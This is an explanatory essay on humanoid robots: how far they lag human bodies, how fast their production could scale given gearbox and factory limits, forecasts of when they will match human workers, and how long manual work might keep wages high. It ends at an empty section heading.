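Crossing mud depends partly on control. A person feels the ground give way and shifts weight before the foot sinks too far, and robots can learn to do something similar. A four-legged robot from KAIST, the university that built RAIBO2, ran along a sandy beach at about 3 metres per second after training on simulated soft ground. Software is less able to help wheeled robots, because wheels that have dug themselves in may have nothing firm to push against, whereas a person can fetch a plank and put it under the wheel.

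Rain is mainly a problem for a robot's hardware. Water blurs camera images, scatters the laser beams that some robots use to measure distance, and gets past worn seals. Waterproof robots exist, but they depend on seals that somebody has to inspect and replace, whereas human skin is waterproof and replaces itself.

Crossing cluttered ground mostly takes judgement. Someone walking through a building site knows that a plastic sheet may hide a hole, that a cable can be stepped over and that a stack of bricks will take some weight. A cautious robot treats all three as obstacles and stops. General AI models already have this kind of knowledge, at least in words, so robots could gain it fairly soon.

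The human advantage will last longer in crawl spaces. A slim adult can squeeze through a gap of about 30 cm, twist round a pipe and work with two strong hands at the other end, whereas a humanoid robot has a rigid torso full of batteries and electronics. Snake-like robots can fit through much smaller gaps, but they have little strength and few tools. They are already the better choice for inspecting a pipe, but a plumber is better at replacing a leaking joint under a floor.

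Improvised repairs need judgement and hands, but these can come from different places. When an explosion crippled the Apollo 13 spacecraft in 1970, carbon dioxide began to build up in the cabin, and the spare filters were the wrong shape for the sockets. Engineers in Houston worked out how to make an adapter from plastic bags, cardboard, suit hoses and tape, then read the instructions over the radio. The crew built it in about an hour. An AI system could now do much of what the engineers did, but few robots could cut the bags, fit the hoses and tape the parts together without a leak.

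## How fast could enough robots be built?

A robot that could do most manual work would replace very few people at first, because hardly any would exist. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If each worked as well and as fast as a person for 140 hours a week, they would do the work of about 133,000 full-time employees. Even if only two billion people do physical work, that is one for every 15,000 of them.

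A company can copy software to a million computers in a day, but it has to build each robot individually. AgiBot, which ships the most humanoids, had made 20,000 by September. The company calls building a lab prototype and setting up mass production "entirely separate challenges" (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

If demand rose sharply in the next year or so, factories could probably make a few million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. If output doubled every year, the total number of humanoids would then pass 100 million between about 2033 and 2035.

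### What robot makers shipped in 2026

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids exist. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000 for the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives a rival firm's count of nearly 25,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites one estimate of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's estimate of more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone.

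Few of these robots do ordinary work. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and recording training data. About 4,000 went to manufacturing (13%) and logistics (5%). Most of the growth in the third quarter came from shops, theme parks and other public places.

In April, Denain and Rivière estimated how quickly the output of each type of robot had been growing:

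| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robot | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drone | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robot | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Robot arm | about 570,000 | 8 years |

The growth in humanoid robots so far is a weak guide to how fast production could grow later. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and people who buy a robot for research or publicity don't need its work to justify its price. The trend for four-legged robots is a better guide, because customers already use them for practical work. Still, humanoid makers have barely begun to automate their own production, so they could keep growing quickly.

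If humanoid shipments double every six months, makers will ship 64,000 in 2026. To reach that, they would have to ship 26,000 in the last quarter, after about 16,000 in the third. If they only match the third quarter, the year's total will be about 54,000, a doubling every seven months.

Forecasts for 2030 depend heavily on how long the recent growth lasts. If the six-month trend continued, it would give 16 million humanoids that year, while the market research firm IDC (2026) expects just over 510,000. So far, cautious forecasts seem to have been too low. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of around 28,000 for all of 2026. Chinese makers had probably shipped more than that by September, though the firms may not count robots in the same way.

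### What a jump in demand can do

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs, employers would want far more of them than anyone could make. Denain and Rivière looked for similar jumps in demand in the past and compared how fast output grew before and after each one. A figure of 2 means that output doubled each year.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
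| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They consider a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 the most relevant range for robots. That range excludes synthetic rubber, which took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, despite government money and wartime urgency. The comparison could mislead in either direction. Robots that replace workers would be worth far more than tanks or shells, so investors might spend more freely. But a robot company can't order car factories to make something else, as wartime governments could.

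Denain and Rivière apply this range to a hypothetical demand shock at the end of 2027. They assume that humanoid output will by then have slowed to doubling every nine months and reached about 200,000 a year. Third-quarter shipments, at an annual rate of about 64,000, are on course for that. Doubling every nine months multiplies output by 2.5 each year, and the wartime speed-ups would raise that to between 3.5 and 5.5. After three years of such growth, production would reach roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

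### Factories and gearboxes

Factories and parts suppliers would struggle to keep up with that. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money is not a constraint. Most Western countries need two years or more, although converting an existing car plant can take as little as six months.

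Making ten million humanoids a year would take about ten square kilometres of factory floor, as much as 20 of Tesla's Texas plants, and between 40,000 and 120,000 workers. The floor space estimate is based on Agility Robotics' target of 10,000 robots a year at its own factory, reduced by 40%. When the study came out, that factory was making only 150 to 500 robots a year.

Most parts wouldn't run short. Manufacturers make seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Existing factories make enough servo motors for about 4.5 million humanoids a year, and enough high-resolution encoders, which measure joint angles, for 1.25 million.

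Reducers, the precision gearboxes in the joints, would run out first. Factories make about three million planetary reducers a year, a type that suits heavily loaded joints such as the hips. A fairly basic humanoid needs six of them:

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

A second type, common in elbows, gives the same limit of 500,000 robots a year, because the world makes two million of these parts a year and each robot needs four. Both figures assume that humanoid makers buy the entire supply, but other machines need these parts too, so the real limit is lower.

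The limit should rise, though. Reducers must be accurate to within micrometres, but making them doesn't require the clean rooms and nanometre precision of a chip plant, and Chinese suppliers are expanding fast. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030 on current plans. A demand shock could multiply output by 10 to 30, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

Building factories would take up much of 2028, leaving about two years of growth at full speed. Denain and Rivière therefore judge that a production rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They find 5 to 10 million a year plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and the factories open on time, while more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

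All of this depends on the demand shock, which is the least certain part of the scenario. In September 2026 the best humanoids finished simple chores in unfamiliar homes just over half the time. They would have to become capable of most manual work within about a year to create a shock at the end of 2027.

### Better hands mean fewer robots

The 500,000 limit applies to humanoids with simple hands. If much of the industry adopted hands as complex as Tesla's, each robot could need three or more times as many reducers. If the need for every type of reducer tripled, today's supply would support only about 170,000 humanoids a year. In practice, most of the extra reducers would be tiny ones for the fingers, and existing suppliers may not be able to make enough of them.

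Denain and Rivière doubt that this will delay the first wave of robots. Warehouses and light manufacturing don't need full dexterity, and better software has often made up for crude grippers. But plumbers, electricians and mechanics do need it. A company with a limited supply of gears can make many robots that move boxes or far fewer that might fix a leak, and it will probably make the box-moving robots first.

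Legs also require scarce parts. A robot with two arms on a wheeled base has no hip or knee joints, so it needs fewer planetary reducers than a walking humanoid. This gives employers with flat floors another reason to prefer wheels.

Breakdowns make the shortage worse. A humanoid that runs day and night and fails every 500 hours uses up nearly half a set of actuators a year. If the fleet doubled every year, spare parts would increase demand for actuators by around 60%. Makers who improve durability could therefore put more robots into service with the same supply of actuators.

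### The first 100 million

Suppose factories make 2 million humanoids in 2030 and double their output every year after that. The total made by the end of year n, counting 2030 as year 1, is:

total = first year's output × (2ⁿ − 1)

The table compares this with a start of 10 million, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière consider plausible. All figures are in millions.

| Year | Made that year | Total so far | Made that year, faster start | Total so far, faster start |
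|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2031 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 30 |
| 2032 | 8 | 14 | 40 | 70 |
| 2033 | 16 | 30 | 80 | 150 |
| 2034 | 32 | 62 | | |
| 2035 | 64 | 126 | | |

The total passes 100 million in 2035 with the slower start and in 2033 with the faster one. Making five times as many robots in 2030 brings the date forward by only two years because a factor of five is little more than two doublings. The doubling time matters more, since the slower start would not reach 100 million until 2038 if output doubled every two years instead. The April study gives production rates for the very end of 2030, and treating them as rates instead of full-year totals would make the dates in the table about six months later.

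The totals don't subtract scrapped robots. This makes little difference while output doubles every year, because about half of all the robots ever made are then less than a year old. Once growth stops, however, scrapping limits the size of the fleet. If production levelled off at 10 million a year and each robot lasted five years, the fleet would never exceed 50 million.

A shortage of materials could also break the pattern. The 64 million humanoids built in 2035 would weigh under 4 million tonnes at 60 kg each, about as much as 2.6 million cars, so the world has plenty of steel and aluminium for them. The supply of rare-earth magnets is more worrying. If each robot needed 3 kg of them for its motors, that year's production would take around 190,000 tonnes, most of what the world now makes in a year.

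### Robots that build robots

In these calculations, people run the factories. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers what happens when robots take over that work. After an early stage in which AI systems direct human workers, robots would staff the mines, foundries and assembly lines that produce more robots. The whole network of machines could then copy itself, even though no single robot would, and its growth would no longer depend on the supply of workers.

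Forethought estimates the first doubling time in two ways. One divides the value of manufacturers' equipment and buildings by the value they add in a year. For the United States in 2022, that is $5.4 trillion divided by $2.6 trillion, or about two years. Highly capable AI managers might make the same equipment two to four times as productive, which would cut the time to a year or less. However, much of what manufacturers make is food, medicine and other goods that can't build anything, and the $5.4 trillion leaves out the power stations and mines that factories depend on.

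The other method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and was twice as productive as the average person, would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it cost $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. New factories and rushed construction would extend that to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human engineers and managers would reduce it to about one year. Double productivity seems generous, since today's robots are typically several times slower than people. At half a person's pace, a robot would take 20 months to pay for itself, not counting the time added by new factories and rushed construction.

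Growth could then accelerate, because manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. If a robot costs half as much to build, the fleet needs half as much labour to build another. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd assumes that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, so they would halve after about three doublings. Forethought expects the growth rate of robots to double after one to five doublings.

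If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. The fleet would grow 512-fold in a little over five years. Growth would have to slow at some point, because if the pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite by the end of the sixth year. Forethought suggests that doubling times might eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies can multiply that fast. But robots would have to smelt metal and make chips to multiply, while fruit flies find their food ready-made.

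In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates in more detail how fast an economy could grow if it put nearly everything it made into making more machines. He assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work, and argues that it could also operate robots. His calculation uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today people consume about four-fifths of output, partly because there would be no one to staff extra factories. If robots staffed them, physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If half the output went to people, it would double every 20 months.

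The two studies agree closely, but they are not independent. Forethought thanks Binder for suggesting the method based on factory equipment, and both studies rely on American data about how much machinery it takes to make machinery.

### What could slow the doubling

The yearly figure applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Binder acknowledges that the present economy has plenty of factories for consumer goods but few for machine tools and robots. He expects the first doubling of total production to take several years, even while robot output climbs from almost nothing to tens of millions. That is faster than the April study presents as plausible, although the study allows only for human labour. A commenter in *Once robots can do physical jobs*, a discussion of Todd's article, guesses that superintelligent AI could raise annual production to a billion humanoids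 in about a year. With present designs, that would require 2,000 times today's output of planetary reducers.

Running the robots would not strain the electricity supply at first. A hundred million humanoids that each drew 394 watts around the clock, as a 70 kg robot might while walking, would use slightly over 1% of the world's electricity. Four more doublings of the number of robots would raise that to nearly a fifth. The mines, smelters and chip plants that supply robot production would need much more electricity than the robots, and power stations take a lot of equipment to build. Binder therefore expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would double closer to every two years than every year.

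Land is a weaker limit. Solar farms to power those 100 million robots would cover very roughly 4,000 square kilometres, or 0.04% of the United States.

Getting permission to use land may take longer than building on it. A new mine often needs more than ten years from discovery to first production, and connecting a large power plant to the grid can take several. Binder accepts that regulation will slow the buildout but thinks it can't stop it, because a country that allowed the robots would grow so much richer that "someone would say yes." A worldwide ban would probably be hard to maintain, but a willing country would also need gear makers, magnet plants and chip factories, and few countries have all three. China, which makes about 95% of humanoids, could build much sooner than most.

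The industrial explosion can't begin until robots can do the work. Binder says hardware is not the bottleneck, because people have done skilled jobs through remote-controlled machines for decades. But such machines, including surgical robots and undersea vehicles, are expensive, specialised and maintained by technicians. Robots that replaced factory workers would have to fit cables, clear jams and repair one another without technicians.

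Robots may not need to master every task before growth speeds up. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This works only if people can learn the remaining task quickly and live near the factories.

If capable robots arrive late, it should take less time to build large numbers of them. The scenario for 2027 starts from production of 200,000 humanoids a year. If IDC's forecast is right, a breakthrough at the end of 2030 would start from more than twice that rate, with at least four times today's supply of reducers.

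## When do forecasters expect robots to match human workers?

Forecasts of when capable robots will arrive range from 2027 to well after 2036, partly because they predict different things. Tesla's date of late 2027 is for selling a product. Volunteer forecasters expect a reliable household robot to exist around 2032, but their forecast doesn't cover how many people will own one. Rodney Brooks doubts that robots in everyday use will come close to human dexterity before 2036. Companies have usually missed their dates, but forecasters have also been too cautious, for example about robots that run and about how much investors would pay for humanoids.

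### What companies promise

At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, Elon Musk said to expect a useful Optimus humanoid, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027 (Modern Robotics, *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026). He had sounded more cautious six weeks earlier, when Tesla had just started production in California. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that he told investors that making 20,000 robots a week was at least a year away and that they shouldn't expect large sales in 2027. Both statements could be true if Tesla keeps most of the robots. It plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 of them practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy.

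Tesla has missed such dates before. Morris (2024) reported one delay in *Tesla’s humanoid robots are going to arrive a bit later*. Fortune (2025) and Engadget's *Elon Musk just told Davos that Tesla will sell humanoid robots* give the targets that followed.

| Date of promise | Target for Optimus | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | At work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024 | Musk moved the date to 2025 three months later |
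| July 2024 | Small numbers for Tesla in 2025, and hopefully many for other companies in 2026 | Tesla now expects to supply other companies from about the end of 2027 |
| January 2025 | Several thousand robots built in 2025 | The first robots of production quality came off the line in October 2026 |
| January 2026 | On sale to the public by the end of 2027 | Still open |

Musk made the last target conditional on very high reliability, safety and range of functions, so a further delay wouldn't strictly contradict it. These dates also help sell Tesla's shares, so they are weak evidence about robots. Statements that go against a company's interest deserve more weight. Agility Robotics' chief technology officer said in December 2025 that his company was still trying to figure out how to make a humanoid that does useful work.

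The consultancy Bain forecast in 2025 that robots would probably do a wide range of physical tasks as cheaply as people by around 2030. But Bain also told most companies that it was too soon to invest much, and the market projections it quotes for 2035 range from $38 billion to more than $200 billion.

### Two sceptical roboticists

Brooks has published dated predictions since 2018 and scores them every year. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) repeats his newest prediction about humanoids, that the dexterity of robots in real use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", though he says it may improve markedly before then. He also expects plenty of robots that people call humanoids within about 15 years, many with wheels and simple grippers. Robots could therefore take over a lot of warehouse work by 2036 without proving him wrong.

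His older predictions are easier to check, because they separate a demonstration from a product. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, lists these among others:

- dexterous robot hands generally available: not before 2030, but by 2040
- a robot that can get around almost any American home: a laboratory demonstration not before 2026, an expensive product not before 2030 and an affordable one not before 2035
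- a robot that helps old people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed: not before 2028
- a robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door: in use not before 2028

"Not before" predictions are easy to get right. Brooks's prediction about parcels will still count as correct if robots start carrying them indoors in 2060. In mid-2026, he marked his predictions about parcels and old people as successes 18 months early because he had seen no convincing demonstration of either. Only his "by" predictions can turn out to be too optimistic, and he wrote "I hope!" beside the one for hands.

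His picture of current robots also goes out of date quickly. In January 2026 he wrote that humanoids had batteries lasting minutes and couldn't recharge themselves, but Atlas now works for about four hours and changes its own battery. In mid-2026 he wrote that nobody had shown a robot getting around cluttered homes, and two months later Figure AI's humanoids were making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. Those trials tested chores but not stairs or narrow gaps, so they only partly show what he described. His objection that humanoids can't physically support a frail person has held up better.

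Ken Goldberg disputes the early dates without relying on a later date of his own. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that Tesla and Nvidia were wrong to think the field had all the ingredients it needed. He contrasted a sentence, which is a single string of words, with a hand, which has around 20 degrees of freedom. If each joint could take just ten positions, six joints would allow a million combinations and 20 would allow 10²⁰, so a robot would need an unimaginable number of examples to cover them.

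The number of possible combinations doesn't show how hard a skill is to learn, though. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁸⁶ strings of 20 words, yet language models learned to write from a tiny share of them, because most strings are nonsense and the useful ones follow patterns. Most combinations of finger positions are useless too. Goldberg's argument is stronger when it relies on the recordings that robots lack, because robots need data to learn the patterns.

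### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey provides little information about physical work alone. In October 2023, Korzekwa and other researchers surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that the wording of the questions affected the forecasts about as much as the respondents' knowledge did. The date for occupations was also 48 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Both questions were about what will be possible, not how many robots will be in use.

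*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that included physical tasks, though few people answered. The median respondent gave a 55% chance that robots would master folding laundry within ten years and 92% within 20. The 16 individual answers for ten years ranged from 10% to 100%. For assembling LEGO, the median answers from 22 people were 58% within ten years and 85% within 20. The median chance given for AI doing well within ten years in the Putnam, a notoriously hard mathematics competition for students, was only 5%. AI had surpassed the best human Putnam scores by the end of 2025, but robots are still slower than people at folding laundry.

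### Houses, computers and nappies

Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts and scores their accuracy, has the most specific questions. For questions about when something will happen, the date given is the one by which forecasters think there is a 50% chance it will have happened.

| What has to happen | Forecast | Forecasters | Date read |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tesla Bots" are available to US consumers | May 2029 | 161 | October 2025 |
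| Robots on the market can build a personal computer on their own | August 2030 | 19 | June 2026 |
| Someone develops a "reliable and general household robot" | August 2032 | 53 | November 2025 |
| General-purpose robots can build a small house on their own | August 2032 | 16 | 5 December 2026 |
| The public can buy a robot that changes a baby's nappy reliably, safely and unassisted | July 2041 | 18 | November 2025 |

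The forecast for a nappy-changing robot comes from Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024). It is nine years later than the forecast for a household robot, which makes sense because a baby wriggles and a mistake could injure it, and because the nappy robot has to be on sale while the household robot only has to exist. The household forecast is very uncertain, with an interquartile range of April 2029 to June 2038.

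Forecasters expect a house-building robot in the same month as a household robot. This is odd, because building even a small house usually involves wiring, plumbing and roofing, which seem harder than tidying and laundry. Small, separate groups made the two forecasts at different times, so their order in the table means little.

Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) shows a similar problem. In October 2025, its 23 forecasters expected makers to sell 3.47 million humanoids for household tasks before 2031. That figure is hard to reconcile with IDC's forecast of about half a million humanoids for all purposes in 2030.

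Forecasts can also change fast. In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*, people forecast whether a robot that can learn new tasks from video will cost under $20,000 before 2030. The forecast rose from 45% in November 2025 to 74% in July 2026, when 112 people had taken part. People would probably give earlier dates today than those in the table from late 2025.

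### Robots in armies

Armies can use robots with much less dexterity than household robots need, so military forecasts are weak evidence of when robots will match human hands. OECD's *Milley predicts AI-powered robots will form one-third of US military* (2024) reports a forecast by the retired American general Mark Milley. He said robots and other autonomous systems, including armed drones, could make up 25% to 33% of US forces within 10 to 15 years, or between 2034 and 2039. It isn't clear how to count these machines against soldiers. If a small drone counts as much as a soldier, an army could reach that share by buying enough drones.

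The Metaculus questions have firmer thresholds. One is whether any national military or state-affiliated armed force will deploy at least 5,000 four-legged robots in an active conflict zone before 2031. The forecast rose from 40% in June 2026, with 46 forecasters, to 50% on 5 December, with 85. Factories already make many times that number of robots every year, so supply is not the obstacle, though the robots do struggle in mud.

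Metaculus' *Will 1,000,000 unmanned ground vehicles be deployed by Russian or Ukrainian forces* has a far higher threshold, a million in a single year before 2031. The forecast fell from 30% in August, with 22 forecasters, to 25% on 5 December, with 53. Ukraine used about 15,000 ground robots in 2025 and expected to use 30,000 in 2026. To reach a million in 2030, the number would have to grow 2.4-fold every year after 2026, and the war would have to last that long.

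On a third question, 17 forecasters in August 2025 expected a G-20 country to field lethal weapons with no human in the loop by May 2031, according to Metaculus (2025). Whether armies give up that much control depends on political decisions at least as much as on robotics.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Self-driving cars, the best-known precedent, took nearly 40 years to get from a working demonstration to a service in a few cities. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, recalls a 1987 talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich. He first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012, and in 2026 Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco.

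Carmakers expected driverless cars much sooner. Ford said in 2016 that it would have driverless taxis by 2021, then shut down its self-driving partner in 2022. Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In January 2025 he promised unsupervised driving in Austin by June. Tesla started carrying passengers there that month, but with an employee in the front seat. Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that its taxis still had a person on board or in a car behind.

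Waymo, however, may have reached one milestone earlier than Brooks predicted. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi would let passengers choose any pickup and drop-off points, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo already comes close to offering this in San Francisco. Brooks hasn't conceded that his prediction was wrong, and he reports that a recent ride ended somewhere other than his house after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

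He also argues that Waymo hasn't delivered what the industry promised, because people still help the cars. Remote staff give the cars guidance in unclear situations, and gig workers earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in December 2025, the cars sent staff so many requests for help with dark traffic lights that replies came late and the waiting cars blocked junctions. This matters for forecasts about robot workers because a robot that seems autonomous in a demonstration can still need enough human help to cancel much of the saving in wages.

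Delivery robots have spread slowly too. In a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, Timothy B. Lee recalled expecting, six years earlier, that pavement robots would be everywhere. Brooks counts at least three people in every robot food delivery: one to load the robot, one on call to steer it, and the customer. Counting the customer is a little unfair, since customers also have to come to the door for a human courier. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said in 2013 that drones might deliver parcels within four or five years, but the company didn't begin regular drone deliveries to American customers until late 2022. On 5 December, 12 Metaculus forecasters expected 500 million drone deliveries worldwide in the busiest year before 2031. Amazon has the same target for the end of the decade, which suggests that some of the forecasters adopted its figure.

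*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) asked machine-learning researchers when AI would outperform people at various activities. This older survey allows a fairer test of forecasts because its respondents had less commercial interest in their predictions.

| Activity | Median date | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | about 2022 | Robots are still slower and less reliable |
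| Translating languages | 2024 | Achieved |
| Writing high-school essays | 2026 | Achieved several years early |
| Driving a lorry | 2027 | Driverless lorries work on a few American routes |
| Beating people in a 5 km street race on two legs | about 2028 | A robot beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026 |
| Working in retail | 2031 | Still open |
| Working as a surgeon | 2053 | Still open |

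The researchers were too optimistic about laundry and too pessimistic about running and essays. Because they erred in both directions, just adding a few years to such forecasts would not correct them, although it would have helped with laundry, the only manual task whose predicted date has passed.

Forecasters have underestimated investment in robots as well as technical progress. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* re-examines its prediction that investment in humanoids would fall because the robots had too few practical uses. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. State of AI had assumed that customers' doubts would limit funding, but investors were betting that better AI would make the robots useful.

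In June 2025, 151 forecasters gave Tesla a 10% chance of building 1,000 identical humanoids by the end of 2027, according to Metaculus' *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots*. The robots would have to walk, pick things up and carry them without human control. That estimate now looks low, because Tesla has a production line running and more than a year left. But Tesla could build 1,000 of these robots even if none did enough useful work to justify its cost.

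### Trends, precedents and bottlenecks

Forecasters who extend a trend assume that whatever caused it will continue. Goldberg warns that steady exponential growth is extremely rare outside microchips. But SpaceX's total number of Falcon 9 launches did grow by 38% a year for eight years, from 46 to 582, which Brooks admits he didn't foresee. Short trends are the most misleading. For example, Playground's projections for robots a year from now differ more than threefold depending on whether they extend the past three months or the past two years.

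Brooks prefers to compare robots with earlier technologies. He finds that new software usually takes 20 years or more to spread, that hardware takes longer, and that technologies which reshaped the economy needed over 50 years of large-scale use to do so. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, he replied that every generation thinks it is special. ChatGPT spread faster than his pattern suggests, gaining hundreds of millions of weekly users within three years, but those users already owned phones and computers, whereas factories still have to build the robots. Such comparisons are better for predicting how fast robots will spread than when engineers will solve a particular problem, because past inventions reveal little about how hard the next one will be.

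A third approach splits the problem into bottlenecks and estimates each one separately. Suppose that robots need better hands, control, durability, safety and prices, and that each has a 50% chance of being good enough by 2032. If the five are independent, the chance that all are ready is:

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

If a single breakthrough in AI would solve all five bottlenecks, the chance of solving them all is 50%. That chance depends almost entirely on how closely the bottlenecks are linked, which forecasters usually have to guess. They may also omit a bottleneck, or include one that companies can avoid, for instance by putting a robot on wheels.

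### If AI speeds up the research

AI systems could shorten some of this work far more than the rest. If r is the number of years of research that AI can speed up, s is how many times faster it goes, and w is the number of years spent on everything else, then:

time remaining = r / s + w

For a robot that would otherwise be six years away, this gives:

| Research that AI can speed up | Twice as fast | 5 times as fast | 20 times as fast |
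|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of the 6 years | 3.5 years | 2 years | 1.3 years |
| 3 of the 6 years | 4.5 years | 3.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 1 of the 6 years | 5.5 years | 5.2 years | 5.1 years |

Dates for a first demonstration are closest to the top row, and dates for mass use are closest to the bottom row. The formula assumes that the slow work starts only when the research ends. Companies can overlap the two, as Tesla is doing by building a factory before its robot's hands are ready.

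Control programs should benefit most from AI, because it can write and test them on a computer, as general language models have begun to do. AI can also try out thousands of motor and gearbox designs in software before anyone builds one. Simulators are harder to improve, because even if AI writes a better simulator of cloth or wet glass, someone still has to measure real cloth and glass to check it.

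Practice on real robots takes hardware as well as ideas, and Tesla first has to build the robots for its academy. If the academy had 20,000 robots working 20 hours a day, they would record about 46 years of experience daily and close Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap in about six years.

Durability tests are harder to speed up. A robot hand that closes every two seconds completes a million grasps in 23 days, so engineers could test a new hand design every month, but checking that a whole robot lasts 30,000 hours takes nearly three and a half years of continuous running. A hundred robots could together run for 30,000 hours in under two weeks, but each would have run for only 300 hours, so the test would miss the parts that wear out later. Engineers can use heat or heavier loads to age parts faster, but they then need some robots that have aged normally to check that the same parts fail.

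Factories lie somewhere in between. Forethought expects growth in physical production to start later than the speed-up in AI research, and to be slower at first. But AI systems that direct human workers could make construction and assembly more productive before robots have good hands. Money may not be the main limit. Thirty-one Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance on 5 December that some company or state will launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031.

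Safety rules may delay walking robots longer than wheeled ones. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a robot that balances on two legs may fall on someone when the power goes. Brooks's former company solved a similar problem in its robot arms with a circuit that made the unpowered motors act as brakes. AI might well invent an equivalent for legs within days, but regulators would still want to see how it performs around people. Problems can also set back a technology after it has been approved. Waymo stopped using motorways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, years after its cars first drove on them.

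Adjusting the published dates for faster research risks counting its effect twice. The forecasters who predicted a house-building robot for 2032 could still update their answers in December 2026, after language models had become much better at controlling robots, so they may already expect AI to do much of the research. There is a better reason to move the household and nappy forecasts earlier, because they were made before that improvement.

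## How long could physical work sustain human wages?

Once AI does most mental work cheaply, physical work could pay better for a while because most products need both kinds of work. Displaced office workers may compete for manual jobs within a few years, which could push wages back down, and capable robots will eventually limit what employers are willing to pay a person. How long the higher wages last depends mainly on how slow robots remain and how much human help they need.

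### Why hands become the bottleneck

Suppose a boiler repair takes an hour of mental work (diagnosis, quotes and paperwork) and an hour of manual work, each costing $50. If AI makes the mental work almost free, competing firms can cut the price from $100 towards $50. More people then want repairs, but the number of repairers hasn't changed, so the price of a repairer's hour rises above $50. Diagnosis is still necessary, but manual work is now the bottleneck, the only task that limits how many boilers get fixed.

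Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. They count work as physical if someone has to be there in person, which includes surgery and classroom teaching, and put about 30% of American workers in that group. The effect on pay depends on how readily buyers can replace physical work with mental work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, s. If people would spend equally on both at equal prices, then:

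mental spending / physical spending = (mental price / physical price)¹⁻ˢ

Suppose the price of mental work falls 100-fold relative to physical work. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.6, Kording and Marinescu's main value, physical work's share of spending rises from half to 86%. If it is 1.33, which they also try, the share falls to 18% because people switch to virtual services, such as an online tutor instead of a teacher. Nobody has measured this elasticity directly. The 0.6 comes from research on machines and workers in American factories.

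### The robot ceiling

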